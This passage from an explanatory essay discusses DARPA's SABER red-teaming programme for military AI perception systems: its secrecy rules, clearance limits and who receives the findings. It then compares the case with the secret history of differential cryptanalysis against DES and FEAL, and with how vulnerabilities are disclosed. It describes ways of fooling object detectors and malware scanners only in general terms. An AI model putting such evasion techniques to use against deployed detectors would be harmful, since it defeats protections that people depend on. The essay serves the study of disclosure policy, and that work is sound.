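| 5–13 | June 2026–February 2027 | Ground vehicles | June, August, November, February |
| 14–22 | March–November 2027 | Drones | March, May, August, November |
| 23–24 | December 2027–January 2028 | Final reports and meeting | None |

On this count, December 2026 is the eleventh month, and the red team should have finished three of the four experiments on ground vehicles, though it may be further behind. DARPA does not seem to have announced any actual test dates, and Kitware may have joined months after BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin.

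### What is public and what is not

As of December 2026, SABER seems to have no public results or research papers. DARPA's programme page describes the aims but lists no findings. Three experiments were due by this date. The tests may be late, DARPA may still be reviewing papers, or it may have decided to release nothing. The lack of published results is not evidence that the attacks worked or failed.

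| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Target systems | A ground vehicle and drones with rotors, and their likely sensors | Their AI models and the details of their software |
| Attacks | Four broad kinds | The techniques and the toolkit |
| Score | The formula and the percentage targets | The weights and the red team's scores |
| Timetable | The planned months | The actual test dates |
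| Contracts | Three companies and the amounts | The companies' detailed plans |
| Results | None | The effects on speed and missions |
| Secrecy rules | The existence of a classification guide, itself CUI | The guide's contents |

A reader can learn how DARPA intends to measure a failure but not whether one occurred.

There is a good reason to keep the effects secret, because an enemy who knew which method slowed the vehicle most could concentrate on it. That reason is weaker for a general technique that also works on public models.

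DARPA's main argument for the programme is that laboratory studies may mislead people about how well attacks work in the field. If secrecy keeps it from publishing any field results, other researchers will have to keep relying on those studies.

### Clearances, universities and non-citizens

The main contractor must be a US organisation that can handle Secret information. It needs at least three US citizens with Secret clearances in key management positions, and enough cleared technical staff. DARPA's solicitation asked for a plan to have enough premises approved for Secret material within 90 days of the award. In its answers to questions, DARPA went further and required the main contractor to be able to store such material before the award. This probably favours established defence companies, since one bidder noted that getting a new secure facility approved can take more than six months.

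Everyone at the exercises needs at least a Secret clearance. An uncleared US citizen may be able to do unclassified research between exercises, if the classification guide permits it. DARPA expected that researchers could probably do "a good amount" of the work this way.

People who are not US citizens can take part only if they are "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. This excludes most international students. Foreign organisations can't take part either. A professor or student with permanent residence may work on a subcontract, but only on parts that involve neither classified information nor CUI. The lead researcher should be a cleared US citizen.

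A university laboratory would therefore have to divide its staff. Suppose a professor has four doctoral students: a cleared citizen, an uncleared citizen, a permanent resident and a student on a visa. Only the cleared student could attend an exercise. The uncleared citizen and the permanent resident might help with unclassified research, but the student on a visa could not work on the programme at all. The professor would need a plan to keep the classified parts from anyone not allowed to see them, even at ordinary group meetings.

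DARPA also restricts publication, because it treats SABER as "non-fundamental research". The solicitation gives two possible reasons: researchers who intend to do fundamental research could not meet the programme's goals, or the work would be likely to disclose how military systems perform. When one bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without restrictions on publication, DARPA replied that it would have to review and approve any potential publication. It told another bidder that this must happen before the researchers submit a paper.

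The work therefore falls outside NSDD-189, and possibly outside the research exclusion from export controls. A university that accepts only unrestricted research would have to decline it, and a doctoral student who joined could not be sure of publishing the results in a thesis. The review requirement applies even though HigherGov lists BAE's contract under "basic research" procedures, because that label refers to how DARPA solicited the bids.

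The rule also covers SABER research on public detectors, even if the researcher learns nothing about any military vehicle. DARPA could have treated some early research as fundamental and restricted only the later work on real vehicles. Its answers mostly ruled this out, though it may still approve papers on general methods.

DARPA discouraged research centres with long-term government ties, including some attached to universities, from bidding as contractors, but it invited them to ask about joining the government team. A university with such a centre can therefore have some staff who see the results, even though most of its academics can't.

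### Who receives the findings

DARPA told bidders that it wanted SABER to assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense". The red team will share feedback with the blue team, but making the blue team's systems more robust is out of scope. GARD, SABER's open predecessor, developed defences and released its tools.

DARPA is paying Kitware and BAE Systems for ways to attack and evaluate military AI systems, though some public descriptions present the work as defensive. Kitware wrote that it would develop techniques "to protect against" attacks, and a Military & Aerospace Electronics headline described BAE Systems as helping to defend military AI. The assessments may well lead to better protection.

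Keeping red-teaming separate from building defences has some merit, because a red team that sells no defence has less reason to go easy on one. The programme also has limited money and only two years. However, somebody else has to pay for the repairs. Skylight's public post put pressure on Cylance to issue a patch, but few people will know about a secret flaw in a vehicle or be able to ask whether the army has fixed it.

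The findings could also have offensive uses. When a bidder asked about ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA said these were within scope. It named US Cyber Command among the intended recipients of the work. A technique that defeats enemy drones may stop working once the enemy reads about it, so the government might have reason to keep it secret even after repairing its own drones.

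DARPA's list of recipients begins with the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic tests of major US weapons. SIGNAL Media also lists DOT&E among the programme's partners. DOT&E reports to Congress every year and publishes an unclassified edition of the report, but since the 2021 fiscal year it has put some details in a separate controlled edition. In December 2024 the Defense Department issued a public manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which covers how to plan and carry out the tests but not how any particular system performed.

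If DOT&E adopts SABER's methods, the public might learn from its annual report that a system had undergone an AI red-team test, and perhaps whether testers found serious problems. The report would be much less likely to include the loss of speed or the methods that caused it.

US officials have said little in public about attempts to deceive military image recognition. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, which she called an unclassified example. Russia had been laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and observers had wondered whether they were there to protect the aircraft from drones.

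Like the phishers' cropped logos, the tyres are a crude form of evasion that needs no calculation. Moore's remark explains why they might work, but it includes no success rate or evidence that any missile missed because of them. A researcher could test a public detector on pictures of bombers with tyres added, but this would not show whether the tyres protect a real aircraft, because a missile may use a different model and other sensors.

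## A weakness kept secret for years: differential cryptanalysis

Outsiders can't judge whether DARPA is right to withhold SABER's results, because that depends on what the results are. In a similar case from cryptography, the secrecy has ended. In the 1970s, designers at IBM knew a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. Other researchers published the method in 1990, and one of the designers later explained what IBM had known.

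### Following a difference through a cipher

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data, such as financial transactions. It scrambles messages in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit secret key. In each of 16 rounds, it mixes part of the key into half of the block and looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The most obvious attack is to try all 2^56 keys, about 72 quadrillion.

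Someone who tries to trace a single message through the rounds soon gets lost, because the unknown key affects every lookup. Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by encrypting two messages and tracing only the difference between them. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose that the messages are 0110 and 0011 and the key is 1010:

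0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100
0011 ⊕ 1010 = 1001

The messages differ by 0101 both before and after this step. Any key would give the same difference, so the attacker can track it without knowing the key.

The S-boxes change the difference, but unevenly. There are 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box that differ by 110100. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two of these pairs. But eight of them never occur, and 0010 occurs for eight pairs.

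This unevenness reveals parts of the key. Suppose one message's bits going into the first S-box are 000001 before the cipher mixes in the key. A second message's bits differ from these by 110100, and the two outputs differ by 0100. Only two inputs to the S-box fit, 010011 and 100111. Undoing the XOR with 000001 leaves two possible values for six bits of the key, 010010 and 100110, instead of 64. A pair of messages with a different starting difference can show which one is right.

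An attacker can't see these intermediate values in a real cipher, so they have to predict them. They get the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages with the same starting difference, and look for pairs whose encrypted versions differ in the predicted way. Each of these pairs is consistent with only some key values, and the right value should turn up most often.

The cost of the attack depends on how often the prediction comes true. The best-known pattern against DES needs three neighbouring S-boxes to give the same outputs for both messages, which happens with probability

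7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

The pattern always holds in the next round, because the bits that enter its S-boxes don't differ. It has to hold for 12 rounds, so the 1-in-234 event has to happen six times, and 234^6 is about 1.6 × 10^14. The attack needs roughly that many chosen messages.

### From 1974 to 1994

Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, described its history in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). A banking customer had asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. By 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, which it called the "T attack", and designed the S-boxes to resist it. The government published the whole cipher, but after discussions with the NSA, the designers withheld the reasons for its design because publishing them would have revealed the method.

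Outsiders noticed that the tables were not random. In 1976 a Stanford group that included the cryptographers Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie worked out several design rules from the tables. Many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher.

Civilian researchers came close to the method in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a Japanese cipher called FEAL-4 by comparing the encryptions of related messages. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in work on FEAL, and papers by Shamir and his colleague Eli Biham soon followed. One of the earliest, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, showed how to break DES with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Biham and Shamir later extended the attack to all 16 rounds.

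Biham and Shamir (1993) report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the IBM team kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret for 18 years. Coppersmith revealed it shortly before the book went to press. When Biham and Shamir asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES that the team had known, he refused to say.

Coppersmith had helped design the S-boxes, so he had an interest in defending them. But readers don't have to rely on his word alone, because anyone can test the published tables.

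### How DES and other ciphers fared

Biham and Shamir tested what would have happened if IBM had filled the S-boxes at random. In 97% of cases, some pattern survived two rounds with a probability of at least 1/8, compared with 1/234 for the real tables. Six such steps in a row would succeed about once in 262,000 attempts, so an attacker would have needed only about a million pairs of messages.

Making each row of an S-box contain every output exactly once, as DES does, would have prevented much of this damage. With the outputs in random order within each row, the attacks they found needed 2^43 to 2^47 pairs, compared with 2^57 for the same version of the attack against the real DES. Changing a single entry in one of DES's S-boxes could reduce the 2^57 pairs to 2^37.

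Ciphers whose designers didn't know about differential cryptanalysis were much weaker against it than DES. The Japanese company NTT designed FEAL to run fast on small processors. The original version, FEAL-4, had four rounds and could be broken with eight chosen messages, or 64 bytes of text. Breaking the full DES with differential cryptanalysis requires over a million gigabytes.

NTT responded to den Boer's attack by doubling the number of rounds, creating FEAL-8. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash*, Biham and Shamir (1991) broke FEAL-8 in under two minutes on a personal computer, using 1,000 pairs of messages. They later reduced the requirement to 128 messages. NTT then offered a version with any even number of rounds and another with a longer key. With up to 31 rounds, the attack was still faster than trying every key, and the longer key did not make it any harder.

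Part of the gap between FEAL and DES comes from the number of rounds. Biham and Shamir's figures allow a fairer comparison:

| Rounds | Chosen messages to break FEAL | Chosen messages to break DES |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 |
| 12 | about 2 million | about 2 billion |
| 16 | about 540 million | about 140 trillion |

DES with four rounds is no stronger than FEAL, but breaking it with 16 rounds takes about 260,000 times as many messages. FEAL's designers therefore lost security by using both a weaker round and too few rounds. They might have avoided both if they had known about differential cryptanalysis, although they also wanted a fast cipher and might have accepted some risk.

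Besides FEAL, differential cryptanalysis broke the 16-round version of Khafre, a cipher by the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle, using about 1,500 encryptions. It also broke an eight-round version of Lucifer, IBM's forerunner of DES, using 24 pairs.

### The case for secrecy

The IBM designers and the NSA feared that publication would help attackers. Coppersmith explained that the method worked against many ciphers, so a paper about DES would also have shown people how to break other systems. The results on FEAL support this, since an attacker who had read the 1991 paper needed only a personal computer and some chosen messages to break that cipher.

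The same concern applies to a new way of deceiving object detectors, because a pattern designed to fool one model often fools others. It applies less to a measurement such as how much one method slowed one vehicle, which would mainly help someone facing that vehicle.

Repairs to systems in use can also be slow. Loeb criticised Skylight for giving Cylance no private notice, but Tesla's refusal to fix the sign reader in its older cars shows that even several months' notice may not be enough. This argument mattered little for DES itself, because IBM had strengthened the cipher before anyone used it. It would have mattered more for FEAL, whose users had to replace a weak version with a stronger one.

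The NSA was also concerned that publishing the design rules would reveal what the United States could do. Coppersmith writes that publication would have weakened the country's "competitive advantage" over others in cryptography. Hickok accepts a similar reason for keeping tests of language models' hacking abilities secret, and that reason could also apply to any SABER work on attacking enemy drones.

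The history of DES doesn't show how much the NSA gained from this advantage. Coppersmith gives no example of a foreign message that the agency read by this method, and it may have had better methods. Even now that the secret is out, outsiders can count the ciphers it left vulnerable but can't measure the intelligence it may have produced.

### The case against secrecy

The most direct objection to secrecy is that other designers repeat a flaw if nobody tells them about it. DARPA's Matt Turek defended the release of GARD's tools on similar grounds. FEAL is a good example, though NTT might not have built a strong cipher even with better information. A government may also see a foreign company's weak cipher as an opportunity, in which case the agency benefits partly from the harm to the cipher's users.

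*Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related argument that machine-learning disclosures should focus more on informing users, rather than mainly informing vendors. It also recommends that they include working demonstrations of attacks, because many models are tailored to their users and defenders may not be able to tell whether a flaw affects them without trying it. A Cylance customer could have used such a demonstration to check whether the patch worked, but an attacker could have done the same, so the timing of disclosure matters.

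Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. People suspected a hidden weakness in DES for years, even though the secret rules had made the cipher stronger. Critics had some reason to distrust the NSA. An encyclopaedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library quotes an account that the agency helped to strengthen the S-boxes but also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 to 48 bits. They compromised on 56, which made trying every key 256 times faster than with 64. Outsiders could debate the key length because it was public. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Nobody could debate the S-boxes in the same way without knowing the attack they were meant to resist.

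Publication helped researchers find flaws in proposed repairs as well as in ciphers. After Biham and Shamir announced their method, several researchers proposed S-boxes in which all output differences were equally common, which seems the natural remedy. Biham and Shamir showed that these would make DES much weaker, because some differences would then disappear more often. An attacker would need only about 2^30 pairs. A secret group could have made and caught the same mistake, but publication let anyone check the proposal.

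Outsiders improved on differential cryptanalysis within a few years of its publication. When Coppersmith wrote his account, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui had recently developed linear cryptanalysis, which requires about a tenth as much text and doesn't require the attacker to choose the messages. The IBM team had missed this attack and, as far as Coppersmith could remember, had not used the design rule that would have been most useful against it. He still thought the attack was no practical threat to DES.

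Rivals may also find a flaw independently. Den Boer, Murphy, and Biham and Shamir all worked on related attacks within about two years of one another, but only after the secret had lasted for well over a decade. If the chance of somebody rediscovering a flaw is 5% a year, it has a 56% chance of coming out within 16 years. At 30% a year, the chance is 66% after three years. Many more people now attack image classifiers than studied civilian ciphers in 1974, so a general technique would probably stay secret for less time. A result about one military vehicle could stay secret longer because few outsiders can test it. The date of publication also doesn't show when another government first knew of a method, since that government might have kept it secret too.

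### Where the comparison fails

Designers could repair ciphers by choosing better S-boxes, adding rounds or encrypting the message several times. With 32 rounds, even FEAL would have taken more work to break by differential cryptanalysis than by trying every key. By contrast, adversarial training and trojan removal only partly repair deceived or trojaned models.

This difference strengthens the arguments for both secrecy and disclosure. If nobody can fix a flaw, attackers can use it for longer once it is published. But buyers who can't repair a model may also have a greater need to know about the flaw, so that they can add another sensor, keep a person involved or choose not to use the model for a dangerous task.

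A cipher's strength is also easier to measure. IBM's designers could calculate how often a difference would pass through an S-box and use that to estimate how much work an attack would take. A developer who tests an image classifier usually learns only that the attacks tried so far have failed. An agency that has secretly strengthened a detector therefore has less reason to be confident than IBM had, and more to gain from outsiders trying to break it.

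The NSA wanted to keep differential cryptanalysis itself secret, whereas the basic attacks on machine learning have been public for years. Lawfare's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a US national commission's finding that companies and researchers had already documented evasion, poisoning and the copying of models. Secrecy can now protect new techniques and results on particular systems, but it can't hide that such models are easy to fool. The history of DES is therefore more relevant to SABER's toolkit than to its speed measurements.

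### Between secrecy and publication

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw they have found or keep it for their own operations. The government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Officials from several agencies weigh the risk to the public against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or defence.

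In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and Microsoft released a patch. An earlier case shows the risk of keeping a flaw secret. In 2017 hackers published a tool, reportedly stolen from the NSA, that exploited another Windows flaw, which the agency had apparently kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and criminals used the tool in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

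The 2017 policy covers newly discovered flaws in "information systems and technologies" that are not yet public. These words seem broad enough to include a trained model, but the policy's statement of purpose doesn't mention models, and there seems to be no public example of agencies applying the process to one. If it does apply, it would cover some flaws much better than others:

- The general fact that small changes can fool neural networks is already public, so there is nothing to decide.
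- A new string of text that gets malware past a popular scanner fits well, because the vendor can act on a warning and an intelligence agency might want to use the string itself.
- A patch that works only on a US Army vehicle fits poorly. The army and its contractor need to know, but the government has no obvious reason to attack its own vehicle.
- A pattern that fools both an enemy's drones and an American company's cameras presents the same dilemma as a software flaw, except that the company may have no complete repair to offer.

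The process may change for other reasons. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that it must adapt because AI will find so many vulnerabilities. He focuses mainly on flaws the government keeps for offensive hacking, so his argument doesn't settle what agencies should do about flaws in models.

A simpler compromise is private notice, as when McAfee warned Tesla and Mobileye months before it published. Microsoft has a severity scale that its staff can use to rank reports of flaws in machine-learning systems. In June 2026 the White House ordered a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, for software flaws that AI systems discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle reports them through an existing platform run by CERT/CC's parent institute. Its stated subject is these software flaws rather than flaws in the AI models themselves.

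Private notice works only if someone decides when the private period ends. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the launch announcement did not specify how long findings would stay among the participants, or whether software companies could share them with customers. Setting an end date would be harder for a flaw in a model, because a vendor without a complete repair could always ask for more time.

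Researchers can also announce a result before publishing the method. Shamir did this in 1989 when he demonstrated his attack on the shortened DES, and Skylight withheld the name of the game for about seven weeks. The announcement warns users, but competitors also learn from it that an attack exists and roughly where to look. Shamir's delay was brief because Murphy published the method in 1990.

Publishing an attack on a stand-in system, such as a shortened version of DES or one of TrojAI's purpose-built models, reveals the method without providing a working attack on the real target. Biham and Shamir used shortened versions of DES because they could not yet break the full cipher efficiently, not to protect its users. Their eight-round attack took less than two minutes. Other designers learned from it what to avoid, while banks that used all 16 rounds remained safe from it.

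Testing an attack on a substitute can give a poor estimate of how vulnerable the real system is. DES was more than eight billion times as hard to break with 16 rounds as with eight, and cryptographers could calculate that increase. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating how hard it is to attack a military drone's object detector from how hard it is to attack a public one.
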